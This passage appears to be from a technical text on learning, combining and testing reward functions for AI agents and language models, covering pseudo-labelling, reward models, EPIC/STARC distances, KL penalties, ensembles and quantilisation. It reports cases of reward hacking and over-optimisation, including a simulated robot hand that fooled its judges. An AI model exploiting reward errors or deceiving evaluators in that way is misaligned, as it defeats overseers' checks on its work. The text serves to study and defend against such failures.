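A few labelled problems could show which majority-vote answers to trust on unlabelled ones. However, *TRAPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that simply mixing labelled and unlabelled problems in training achieves little. Training on 1,000 labelled problems gave an average score of 39.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, and adding 3,000 unlabelled problems with majority-vote rewards gave 39.2%.

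TRAPO uses the labelled problems to select unlabelled ones:

1. In each pass through the data, have the model answer every problem several times, and record its pass rate. For a labelled problem, this is the share of attempts that match the known answer. For an unlabelled one, it is the share that match the majority.
2. At first, train only on the labelled problems.
3. Compare the history of each unlabelled problem's pass rates with the average history of the labelled ones.
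4. Select the unlabelled problems whose histories are most similar, plus any whose similarity exceeds a fixed threshold.
5. Train on the labelled and selected problems, add the selected histories to the reference average, and repeat.

Similarity is the cosine between the two lists of pass rates. Suppose the labelled problems have average pass rates of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 over three passes. An unlabelled problem with rates of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 has a similarity of 0.999. A problem where the model agreed with itself 90% of the time in every pass has a similarity of 0.93, and one whose rates fell from 0.8 to 0.6 to 0.4 has a similarity of 0.79.

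The idea is that if learning from the labelled problems also makes the model's answers to an unlabelled problem more consistent, the model is probably applying something it has learned correctly. But the pass rate on an unlabelled problem measures only agreement among the model's answers. If the model gradually settled on a wrong answer, its pass-rate history would look just as good. The initial training on labelled problems gives some protection, because at that stage the model gets no reward for agreeing with itself.

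Yang and colleagues checked the idea using the true answers. Training on the 10% of problems whose true pass rates best matched the labelled ones gave results over 40% better than training on the worst-matching 10%. They also report a strong correlation with majority-based pass rates, which are all the method has in practice. Their best results came from using only the best-matching 30% of the unlabelled problems.

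### Checking the claim about 10% of the labels

The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics. The last column shows the average on three benchmarks from other subjects.

| Training data | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 45,000 unlabelled, majority vote | 38.2% | 52.4% |
| 1,000 labelled | 39.4% | 52.1% |
| 1,000 labelled + 3,000 unlabelled, TRAPO | 42.6% | 56.1% |
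| 4,000 labelled | 43.1% | 56.7% |
| 4,000 labelled + 12,000 unlabelled, TRAPO | 45.6% | 59.7% |
| 45,000 labelled | 45.5% | 57.3% |

Yang and colleagues' average scores support the claim that TRAPO with 4,000 labels performs about as well as training on 45,000 labels, though its average lead of 0.1 points in mathematics is too small to mean much. They claim in their abstract that TRAPO does better on all benchmarks, but it does worse on two mathematics competitions, AIME 2024 (24.3% against 25.1%) and AMC (60.0% against 62.0%), and ties on the Minerva benchmark.

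Matching the full set of labels is also a smaller gain than it sounds, because 4,000 labels alone give 43.1% and the other 41,000 add only 2.4 points.

The comparison between 1,000 and 4,000 labels is more informative because TRAPO used 4,000 problems. Labelling the other 3,000 would have raised the mathematics score by 3.7 points, and TRAPO gained 3.2 without those labels. This is good evidence that selecting pseudo-labels can work on problems of this kind.

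Selection mattered more when the unlabelled problems came from other subjects. With 1,000 labelled mathematics problems and 1,000 unlabelled problems from elsewhere, TRAPO scored 41.0% in mathematics, compared with 41.9% when all 2,000 had labels. Training on the 1,000 labelled mathematics problems alone gave 39.4%, and adding the unlabelled problems with majority-vote labels and no selection lowered this to 35.2%.

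*DECOMPOSERL* (Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro, 2026) uses majority votes on a task with only two answers, deciding whether a document supports or refutes a claim. The model breaks the claim into questions, answers them from the document and gives a verdict. For claims without labels, part of the reward depends on whether the verdict agrees with the majority. The model scored 84.6% on nine benchmarks when trained with labels for 10% of the claims, and 86.3% when trained with all the labels.

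But the same model scored 83.7% before this training, so the version with few labels achieved only about a third of the possible improvement. On two less familiar benchmarks, that version scored 69.7%, compared with 69.8% under full supervision and 68.5% before training, when the model was prompted to reason step by step. The main results don't include a model trained only on the labelled 10%, so they don't show whether the majority votes helped.

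The training set also depended on labels that a designer with only a few labels wouldn't have. Roy Dipta and colleagues reduced about 155,000 labelled claims to 5,464, using the labels to discard claims that seemed too easy or wrongly labelled and to balance the two verdicts. They hid 90% of the labels only after this selection.

### Reward models trained on unlabelled answers

Tasks without a single right answer usually need a reward model, and training one takes many human comparisons. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reduces the reliance on comparisons by training the reward model in two stages. The model first learns to write two different answers to each prompt, without being told which is better. It then learns from labelled comparisons to output "A" or "B" for the better of two answers. The first stage is meant to teach the model how answers relate to prompts and to each other,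 so that it only has to learn from the labels which answers people prefer.

The model scores an answer by comparing it with a reference answer. It does this twice, once with each answer first, and averages the two probabilities that the scored answer is better. This reduces any bias towards the answer in a particular position.

Wang and colleagues also use label smoothing, which tells the model to be only 90% sure of each human choice. They show that this amounts to adding a penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss:

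−log σ(z_A − z_B) + 0.1 × (z_A − z_B),

where z_A and z_B are the model's scores for the two choices, and the person preferred A. Without the penalty, the model can always reduce its loss by widening the gap between the scores. With it, the best gap is log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2. A single mistaken label therefore can't push the model towards complete certainty.

With Llama-3.1-8B as the starting model, GRAM was on average 11.0 points more accurate on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, than an ordinary reward model that scores answers directly. It was 5.1 points more accurate than a model that chooses between answers but skips the first stage and the smoothing. The baselines trained on the same preference data, so GRAM did not benefit from extra labels. But its "unlabelled" data were 400,000 pairs from a preference dataset with the labels hidden, and the gains might be smaller with pairs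 that nobody had collected for comparison.

The later GRAM-R² uses unlabelled data to train a reward model that writes out reasons for its choices. Through self-training, the model learns partly from its own judgments. The reasons may help people spot mistakes, but they are not independent evidence that a judgment is right.

### What the theory of self-rewarding models proves

Self-rewarding language models score their own answers and train on those scores, without any labels. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple version in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the model gives it. A penalty keeps each new model close to the previous one.

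Suppose the model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%. If the penalty has a weight of 1, the ideal update squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. The more common answer rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three.

The main theorem concerns a model that trains on n examples in each of T rounds. It limits how often the final model gives its own most likely answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the limit is

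1/(γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀/(1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)].

κ₀ measures how uncertain the starting model is. It is the average of 1 divided by the probability of the most likely answer, so a model whose most likely answer has a probability of 1% on every prompt has κ₀ = 100. The effect of κ₀ shrinks quickly with more rounds. With 10,000 examples and c = 0.01, every two extra rounds divide the effect by 11. Fu and colleagues also prove that a single round can't reliably overcome high initial uncertainty.

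The theorem has four main assumptions:

- The ideal update at each round is one that the model can represent.
- The weight β that controls the size of the updates is small, at most about 1/√n.
- The most likely answer always has a probability of at least c, for every prompt and in every round.
- The most likely answer always leads the next one by at least γ, measured as a difference in log probability.

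The last two cover all of training, not just its start, so the theorem assumes part of the stability it is supposed to explain.

Fu and colleagues prove that the model becomes more confident in the answers it already rates most likely, though they describe this result as a guarantee of improving alignment. The theorem doesn't require those answers to be correct. If the model starts out giving a wrong answer the highest probability, the same process makes it nearly certain of that answer.

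### How collapse shows

This kind of training can still improve accuracy. Suppose a model chooses between two answers on each of 100 problems and gives one of them 60% of the time. Training then makes it always give that more common answer, so its final accuracy depends on how many of those answers are correct.

| Favourite answers that are right | Agreement before and after | Accuracy before and after |
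|---|---|---|
| 70 of 100 | 60% → 100% | 54% → 70% |
| 30 of 100 | 60% → 100% | 46% → 30% |

In the first row, the model gains 16 points without learning anything new, because it stops giving answers to which it already assigned a lower probability. In the second row, it loses 16 points. Agreement and the majority-vote reward each rise by the same amount in both rows, so a developer who watched only those two measures couldn't tell whether the model was improving or collapsing.

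The warning sign is that the model's attempts agree more often while its accuracy falls on held-out problems with known answers. Yang and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed within tens of training steps when it trained without labels, so the developer needs to check often. Once all the attempts at a problem agree, they all get the same reward, and GRPO can't use that reward to move the model away from a wrong answer. The developer then has to go back to an earlier version of the model or supply the correct answer.

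### Which labels to hold back

The most useful labels for training are often poor for testing. Labelled successes contain no failures, active queries concentrate on cases where the model is uncertain, and methods like TRAPO select problems where the votes look reliable. Accuracy on any of these samples may differ greatly from accuracy on the rest of the data.

A good rule is to draw a random sample from the cases the agent will face before choosing any labels for training, and to keep the sample's labels out of training. If the unlabelled data come from several sources, the sample should include enough cases from each to measure them separately. In the robot-arm example, random frames would have included successes from the right, and their low scores would have exposed the error.

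The developer will also want labels for choosing thresholds and deciding when to stop. These should come from a separate random sample, because a model chosen for its score on one set of cases tends to do better on those cases than on new ones. The developer should also separately sample cases with very high predicted rewards, since the agent will try to reach them. The agent will reach new situations as its behaviour changes, and the developer has to label some of those.

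With 200 held-back problems and an accuracy of 60%, the standard error is about 3.5 points, which is small enough to notice a fall of 10 points but not one of 3. Even when there are only a few hundred labels, the last hundred may be more useful for testing than for training, because Konyushkova and colleagues found that extra frame labels added little once the reward model was also using unlabelled data.

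## Combining sources and testing the learned reward

A designer who has held back some labels for testing often has other evidence, such as a few demonstrations, a formula an engineer wrote for an earlier version, or a log of when someone switched the robot off. Each source covers cases the others leave out. To use them together, the designer needs a common measure of how strongly each source favours one reward over another.

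### Every kind of evidence as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of evidence as a person's choice from a set of options. Each option stands for some behaviour by the robot, and the person is likelier to pick an option that stands for better behaviour:

P(c | r) = exp(β·r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β·r(ψ(c′))), summed over all the options c′.

Here c is the chosen option, ψ(c) is the trajectory it stands for, r is that trajectory's total reward, and β measures how reliably the person chooses well. This is the Boltzmann-rational model, extended from actions to anything a person might do. With two trajectories and β = 1, it becomes the Bradley–Terry model.

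| Evidence | Options the person had | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories shown | Itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have performed | Itself |
| Switching the robot off | Switching off, or doing nothing | Stopping there, or carrying on as planned |
| Spoken instruction | Every instruction the person might have given | All the trajectories that fit it |
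| Praise or punishment | Praise, or punishment | What the robot did, or what the person expected |
| Hand-written reward | Every formula the designer might have written | The robot's behaviour under it in training |

Suppose someone switches a robot off as it reaches for a vase. With β = 1, the probability that they do this is 88% under a reward function that makes stopping worth 2 more than carrying on, and 12% under one that makes it worth 2 less. Switching the robot off is therefore evidence for the first reward function over the second by about 7 to 1.

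People rarely list the options they are choosing from, so the designer has to specify them. A robot told not to go into the water could obey by standing still, but a person who wanted that would probably have said so. A model accounts for this if its options include the instruction to stand still. If the designer gets the options wrong, the inference goes wrong too. For example, if the model assumes that a demonstrator could have used a top shelf she can't reach, she will seem to dislike that shelf.

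Jeon and colleagues don't discuss stories, but their method suggests a way to include them. The teller chooses from the stories they could have told, and each story must be mapped to every trajectory that fits it, including trajectories with steps the teller left out. Otherwise the model would treat a teller who doesn't mention paying as someone who prefers not to pay.

### Multiplying the evidence

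If the pieces of evidence are independent once the reward is fixed, the designer can multiply their likelihoods. Suppose rewards A and B start at even odds. A demonstration is four times as likely under A, so the odds become 4 to 1 for A. A careful label is nine times as likely under B, so the odds become 4 to 9. B now has a probability of 9/13, or about 69%.

Suppose five people give the same demonstration. Multiplying five factors of 4 gives odds of 1,024 to 9 in favor of A, so A's probability is now 99%. But if all five copied one instructor's bad habit, they amount to a single demonstration, and B's probability should still be 69%.

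The designer can build this suspicion into the model. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a shared habit would produce the demonstrations under either reward, and that otherwise each demonstration has a probability of 80% under A and 20% under B. The likelihoods under A and B are then 0.84 and 0.36 for one demonstration, and 0.462 and 0.200 for five, a ratio of about 2.3 to 1 in both cases. With the label included, the probability of B is 79% after one demonstration and 80% after five. The other four demonstrations add almost nothing because a shared habit explains their agreement just as well.

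Multiplying the likelihoods from different sources can hide a conflict between them. Suppose rewards A and B start out equally likely, then five independent demonstrations favour A and three independent labels favour B. Each demonstration has a probability of 80% under A and 20% under B, and each label has a probability of 10% under A and 90% under B. The update gives A a probability of 58%, which looks like ordinary uncertainty. But this combination of evidence had a probability of only about 1 in 3,000 under A and 1 in 4,300 under B. The most likely combination under A, in which all eight favour A, had a probability of 24%. At least one source probably doesn't behave as the model assumes, and the designer should find out which before using the result.

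If the designer assumes instead that people always choose the best option, each choice rules out every reward under which another option would have been better. Conflicting sources can together rule out every reward, which at least makes the problem obvious.

### Experiments with demonstrations and comparisons

Jeon and colleagues tested whether a mixture of sources works better than one. They used eight grid worlds of 25 by 25 squares, four for asking questions and four for testing. At each of ten steps, the program asked a simulated person for the demonstration or comparison expected to rule out the most possible rewards. Demonstrations ruled out many rewards early but then added little, while comparisons worked more slowly but ended up more precise. A program that could use both asked for demonstrations first and comparisons later, and combined their advantages. Two other groups, working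 on robot motion and Atari games, had already chosen this order by hand.

In a separate case study, a robot arm had to trade off efficiency against its distances from a person and a table. A hand-written reward worked in two training environments, but many other rewards fitted that behaviour equally well, and some of them led the arm too close to the person in new environments. One improved trajectory and one comparison ruled out enough of these rewards that all the remaining ones led to the right behaviour in all four environments.

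The simulated people in the grid worlds always answered correctly, so these results don't show what happens when sources disagree. Jeon and colleagues warn that if the robot's model of the person is wrong, it may infer a worse reward than a designer could write by hand.

### A hand-written reward as evidence

The last row of the table comes from earlier work by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*. They assume that a designer tests a formula in some training environment and is likelier to write one that produces good behaviour there:

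P(written weights | true weights w) ∝ exp(β·w·φ),

where φ is the average total of each feature that a robot collects in the training environment when it optimises the written weights.

In one example, Alice writes a reward for a robot that will cross dirt and grass. She wants it to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass, and she doesn't think of lava. Her formula gives lava a weight of 0, but the training environment contains no lava, so a weight of −100 would have led to the same behaviour there. This means the formula is no evidence for one weight over the other. The robot therefore remains uncertain about lava and can plan for the worst of the rewards it considers plausible.

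An exact calculation would require solving a planning problem for every formula Alice might have written. One shortcut is to run the robot on her formula in the training environment, count its behaviour as β demonstrations and apply maximum-entropy IRL. The designer sets β higher if they trust Alice more.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on maps with 5% lava after training on maps without any. When the features identified each type of terrain, the robot reliably avoided the lava. It also avoided lava when two sensors whose readings had always matched during training gave conflicting readings, one registering lava as the target and the other as grass. The robot went to a target that both sensors registered as the target. In a harder version, 50 numbers described each square, and no feature identified lava. The method still worked well with a reward fitted directly to those numbers.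 It did much worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target.

Planning for the worst case across several plausible rewards requires them to share a zero point. Suppose one reward gives 3 for going left and 2 for going right, and another gives 0 and 1. The worst cases are 0 for left and 1 for right, so the robot goes right. Adding 10 to both values in the second reward doesn't change which direction it favours, but the worst cases become 3 for left and 2 for right, so the robot goes left. The researchers tried three ways of fixing the zero point, and setting it at the average features of the training behaviour worked best. They expect the right choice to vary between tasks.

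A cautious robot also avoids good surprises, such as a pot of gold that the designer never mentioned. The 2017 method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features and that the designer's errors are independent. The researchers didn't test it with human designers. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) relaxes the first assumption by allowing any set of possible true rewards that permits approximate Bayesian inference.

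*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has the designer write a separate reward for each environment and treats each one as an observation of the same true reward. This reduced the work for designers and improved performance. But a designer who forgets to account for lava in one environment will probably forget it in the next, so ten rewards from the same person may provide much less information than ten independent ones.

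### Adding trajectories of unknown quality

A designer may also have a few expert demonstrations and many recordings of people whose skill nobody has checked. Audiffren, Valko and colleagues (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method for this called MESSI. It doesn't try to sort the recordings into good and bad. Instead, it looks for a reward that explains the expert and gives similar totals to similar trajectories, by maximising

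log P(expert's trajectories | r) − λ × (1/2n) Σ s(τ, τ′)·(r(τ) − r(τ′))².

The sum covers all pairs of the n trajectories, s measures the similarity of a pair, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the rewards of two trajectories differ by 2, the pair adds 3.6 to the sum when their similarity is 0.9, but 0.4 when it is 0.1.

In a simulation of a four-lane motorway, MESSI had one expert trajectory and 20 unlabelled ones. The expert avoided collisions but stayed on the left, although the true reward didn't require this. When at least 15% of the unlabelled trajectories came from drivers with the expert's reward, MESSI learned policies that crashed and left the road less often than those learned by maximum-entropy IRL. When none did, MESSI performed worse than if it had ignored the unlabelled data, and adding more unlabelled trajectories made it worse still. A designer can check for this problem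 by asking an expert to rate 50 randomly chosen trajectories before using the rest. If 15% of the trajectories were good, the chance that all 50 were bad would be only 0.03%.

The researchers also tried estimating how likely the expert was to produce each unlabelled trajectory and using these probabilities as training weights. This usually did worse than MESSI because errors in the estimates grew from one round to the next.

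### Error on held-out data

The quickest test of a learned reward, whatever its source, is to compare its predictions with labels or choices not used to fit it. This can catch a reward model that has memorised its training data, a missing feature that affects many cases, or a noise level that doesn't match people's choices. But Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that a test set only shows that the reward is accurate on similar data, and that an agent optimising the reward encounters different data.

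Suppose a learned reward is right in 999 of 1,000 states and too high by 10 in the remaining one. Its mean error is only 0.01. If all the true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the faulty state has the highest learned reward, so an agent that can choose any state goes there. A random test sample of 200 states has an 80% chance of missing that state. Even a sample that includes it has a mean error of only 0.05, so the designer should look at the largest errors as well as the average.

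The damage depends on how hard the agent optimises. Suppose the true quality of a language model's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, except that one answer in 1,000 is worthless but gets a learned reward of 10. The developers generate N answers and keep the one with the highest learned reward.

| Answers generated | Chance of keeping a worthless one | Average learned reward | Average true quality |
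|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 3.0% | 1.23 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.85 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 6.69 | 0.37 |

Choosing among a few answers helps, because the learned reward is nearly always right. Past about 30 answers, true quality falls while the learned reward keeps rising, which is called over-optimisation. The reward model is the same in every row, so the developers can't use its held-out error to decide where to stop.

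The same pattern occurs in training. When Wiliński and colleagues trained a model against a frozen discriminator, its answers grew longer and longer. That fault affected every answer, so over-optimisation can occur without a rare error like the one in the table.

### Distance between reward functions

If the designer has another reward to compare with, a distance between the two can measure how differently they would make an agent behave. The average difference between the reward values is unsuitable because potential shaping can change those values without changing the best policy.

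Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the equivalent-policy invariant comparison, or EPIC. It works in three steps:

1. Remove potential shaping from each reward, by calculating C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)], where S, A and S′ are random states and actions.
2. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions.
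3. Take √((1 − ρ)/2) as the distance.

The first step works because raising the potential of s lowers R(s, a, s′) and the average of R(s, A, S′) by the same amount, so subtracting one from the other cancels the change. Differences in scale don't affect the correlation in the next step. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on a simulated maze, where an agent has to go round a wall to reach a goal. They fitted rewards in four ways and measured each one's distance from the true reward on transitions from random behaviour, an expert's behaviour and a mixture of both. They also trained new agents on each fitted reward and scored those agents with the true reward.

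| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return in the maze | Return with the wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
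| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four fitted rewards, a small distance predicted a good return, even after the wall moved. The researchers designed "Mirage" to defeat the test. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot behind the wall, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. Random agents rarely get that far and experts have no reason to go there, so only the mixture exposed the fault. Its expert actions took the agent round the wall, and its random actions then took it near the spot. Test data should therefore include behaviour from people or agents who know the task but sometimes wander.

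Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret is at most

16K × ‖R‖ × D / (1 − γ),

where D is the distance, ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward, and K is the largest factor by which any transition is commoner under the best policies than in the test data. This bound is loose. With K = 1, ‖R‖ = 1, γ = 0.99 and D = 0.04, it allows a regret of 64, although an agent that earned 1 at every step would collect only 100. The distance is more useful for ranking rewards than for guaranteeing performance.

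*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC's first step pairs states at random, so it may include transitions that never happen, and a learned reward is often inaccurate on those. The paper's distance, DARD, avoids this by using the environment's transition probabilities. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses comparisons where the data cover few of the possible transitions.

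STARC (standardised reward comparison) also accounts for the environment. One version subtracts the value of the current state from each reward and adds the discounted value of the next state, calculating both values for a fixed policy such as choosing actions at random. It then scales the reward functions to the same size and measures the difference between them.

The earlier task with states A, X and Y shows why the environment matters. The shaped reward gave 5 for action R and −5 for leaving Y, where the true reward gave 0 for both. In the training environment, both rewards become 0.5 for L and −0.5 for R after adjustment, so the distance between them is 0. If R leads to X instead, the adjusted true rewards are still 0.5 and −0.5, but the adjusted shaped rewards are −2 and 2, which are exact opposites of the true ones after scaling. A designer should therefore calculate the distance using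 transitions from the environment where the agent will work.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a small STARC distance guarantees low regret and that a large one means some choice of policies has high regret. In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.86 for STARC and 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD. In a simulated robot arm with continuous movements, the estimated distances were unreliable, although their rankings were correct. Two equivalent rewards had an estimated distance of 0.90 instead of 0, compared with 1.71 for opposite rewards.

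All these distances are measured against a reference reward, but outside simulations nobody has the true reward. Gleave and colleagues suggest using a stand-in fitted to a much larger set of human data. If the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward and the learned reward is within 0.10 of the stand-in, then the learned reward is within 0.15 of the true reward. They also suggest comparing rewards from several methods and trusting the largest group that agree. But methods that share a data set also share its biases, so their agreement may be weak evidence that the rewards are correct.

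### What the reward responds to

Designers can also test the reward by changing something that shouldn't matter and checking whether the reward changes. For instance, they could add polite filler to 100 answers and, separately, introduce a factual mistake into the same answers. If filler raises the reward by 0.7 on average and a mistake lowers it by 0.5, an agent can gain reward by adding filler even if it also makes a mistake.

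This can reveal a fault before any agent has exploited it, and in situations the data never cover. But designers only test changes they think of. To find faults those changes miss, they can search for the inputs with the highest learned reward and read or watch them. In the example with one faulty state in 1,000, this would reveal the error immediately. The search is harder when the inputs are long texts or videos, because no program can try them all.

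If the reward is a weighted sum, designers can read the weights directly, but the weights can be misleading where the data provide little evidence. Abbeel and Ng's program gave a large negative weight to a lane that its demonstrator had never entered.

### Training a new policy from scratch

The next test is to train a new agent on the finished reward. AIRL trains an agent and a reward together. In the maze, the agents from that joint training did well, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1, but new agents trained on the same rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7. Gleave and colleagues think the rewards were reasonable along the paths the original agents took, but wrong on the paths a new agent tries while learning. The maze came from Fu and colleagues' study of AIRL, which had reported much better transfer, so a reward should still get this test even if it has succeeded in one experiment.

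An agent may perform badly even with a good learned reward, because the training itself can fail. In a simulator, the designer can check for this by training another agent on the true reward with the same algorithm. Outside a simulator, they can use a simpler task whose reward they trust. They should also repeat the training with different random starting points, as the maze experiment did nine times for each reward. The algorithm used for testing should be at least as strong as the one they will deploy. Konyushkova and colleagues' learned rewards, for example, worked with a cautious algorithm but failed with one that optimised more freely.

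A good test result can also be misleading, because a reward that identifies only the best option correctly, like the Boltzmann model fitted to options A, B and C earlier, will pass until that option becomes unavailable. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, two rewards lead to the same route past a cliff when every move succeeds, but to different routes when the agent sometimes slips. The designer should therefore repeat the test with the preferred option removed, and under any other changes that seem likely to occur in use.

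### Evidence the reward never saw

A high score on the learned reward doesn't show that the new agent behaves well, because the agent was trained to get a high score. Someone has to judge the behaviour by other means, such as a sensor that the reward doesn't use, the outcome some weeks later, or people who watch the agent without knowing its score. Harrison and Riedl's test of their simulated robbery wasn't independent of the reward, because both used the same matches between events and actions.

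A designer with several sources can reserve one for this test. For example, they could fit the reward to demonstrations and labels, then ask people to compare the agent's behaviour with the demonstrators'. New people are better judges than the original labellers, who may repeat their mistakes. Judging the agent at several points during training can also show when it begins to over-optimise, because the learned reward keeps rising while the judges' ratings fall.

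This check is the only one of the five that can reveal a mistake shared by all the data behind the reward. It still misses mistakes that the judges share and behaviour that deceives them, as when the simulated robot hand hovered in front of the ball. It is also poor at detecting rare failures. Even if 300 independent runs contain no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent that acts 10,000 times a day would fail 100 times a day.

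### Penalties and ensembles

No test finds every error, so designers also limit how far an agent can exploit the ones that remain. Developers of language models usually penalise the model for drifting from its starting point. If π₀ is the starting policy and λ is the weight of a KL penalty, the ideal result for a single choice is

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) × exp(r(a)/λ).

Suppose the starting model gives a worthless answer once in 1,000 times, and the learned reward rates that answer 10 higher than all the others. With λ = 1, training multiplies that answer's weight by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the trained model gives it 96% of the time. With λ = 5, the factor is only 7.4, and the model gives it 0.7% of the time. But the stronger penalty also limits real improvement. If two answers start out equally likely and one is better by 1, training raises the better answer's share to 73% with λ = 1 but only 55%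 with λ = 5. The designer has to choose λ without knowing the size of the largest error.

A penalty also keeps the model close to the starting model's behaviour, including its faults. It works best when that behaviour is already acceptable and the largest errors concern things the model would almost never do.

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained from different starting points or on different parts of the data. The models tend to disagree where the data are sparse, and the designer can lower the reward there. Suppose five models each rate a good answer at 0.8, and rate a worthless one at 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The worthless answer has the higher average, 2.0, so averaging isn't enough. Taking the lowest score gives 0.8 to the good answer and 0 to the worthless one.

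Using the lowest score raises the same problem as worst-case planning in inverse reward design, because the result depends on where each model has its zero. Reward models trained on comparisons have no natural zero, so the designer has to set one, for example by giving the same reference answer a score of 0 in every model. A more serious problem is that models trained on the same data can make the same mistake. If all five learned that longer answers are better, they will all score a long, useless answer highly, and the ensemble will treat it as safe.

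### Quantilisation

An agent can also avoid taking the single best-looking option. A quantilising agent finds all the states whose observed reward is above some threshold, picks one at random and stays there. Everitt and colleagues prove that if at most q of S states are corrupt, and the threshold is 1 − √(q/S), the average regret per step is at most

1 − (1 − √(q/S))².

With one corrupt state in 1,000, the threshold is 0.968. Under the paper's assumptions, at least about 32 states reach it, so the chance of picking the corrupt one is at most about 3.2%. The agent's average true reward is then at least 0.968 × 0.968, or about 0.94 out of 1, and its regret is at most about 0.06. Under the same assumptions, the careful agent that settles in the best-looking state can have a regret close to 1.

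| Corrupt states | Regret per step, at most |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02 |
| 0.1% | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.19 |
| 10% | 0.53 |

The guarantee requires both rare corruption and the easy environment described earlier, where the agent can stay in any state and high rewards are common. For instance, at least 10% of the states must have a true reward of 0.9 or more. Many tasks don't meet this condition. If a robot has one successful final state and one corrupt state that looks equally good, it has only a 50% chance of picking the right one.

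Quantilisation also can't correct an error that affects most of the high-reward states. If a learned reward overrates long answers, nearly all of the top 3% may be long, so a random choice among them would still usually be a long answer.

Randomising an agent's actions protects it less from corrupt rewards than quantilising does. Everitt and colleagues describe a choice in which one action leads to a good state and all the others lead to a corrupt state that looks slightly better. With 100 actions, an agent that picks actions at random reaches the good state only 1% of the time. A quantilising agent picks randomly between the two states, so it reaches the good one half the time.

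Most agents can't collect reward by staying in one place, so Everitt and colleagues also define a version that chooses among policies. It selects policies that earn their rewards in separate groups of states, because otherwise many of them might depend on the same corrupt state. The agent first has to estimate the value of every policy, and even with 10 states and 4 actions, there are about a million policies that always take the same action in a given state. The researchers call this version unsuitable for practical use and leave an approximation to later research.

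### When to accept a learned reward

The designer should accept a learned reward only for a particular environment, training algorithm and limit on how long or how hard to optimise. Before seeing the test results, they should set the pass marks, including the highest failure rate acceptable for that use.

It is reasonable to accept the reward for that use if all of these hold:

- Its largest errors on random held-out cases, and on the cases it rates highest, are too small to change which behaviour is best.
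- Changes that shouldn't matter affect it much less than changes that should.
- Other rewards that fit the evidence equally well lead to acceptable behaviour in the environment where the agent will work.
- Several new agents, trained from scratch to the planned limit, satisfy judges whose evidence played no part in fitting the reward.
- Those agents do better than a policy that simply copies the demonstrations, if there are any. Otherwise the copy is the safer choice.

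If, before training reaches the planned limit, the judges' ratings fall while the learned reward rises, the designer should reject the reward. Stopping earlier may help, but the earlier limit needs its own test with new agents, because the best stopping point may have been luck. An unexplained conflict between sources is also a reason to reject the reward, even if the combined reward's estimated uncertainty is low.

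Some uses require a failure rate below one in 10,000 runs, and showing this would take about 30,000 independent runs without a failure. If that many runs aren't possible, the designer needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on the reward, such as a physical limit on what the robot can do or a person who approves each action. The reward also needs new tests when the training algorithm becomes stronger or the environment changes, since either can lead the agent to states where nobody has checked the reward.
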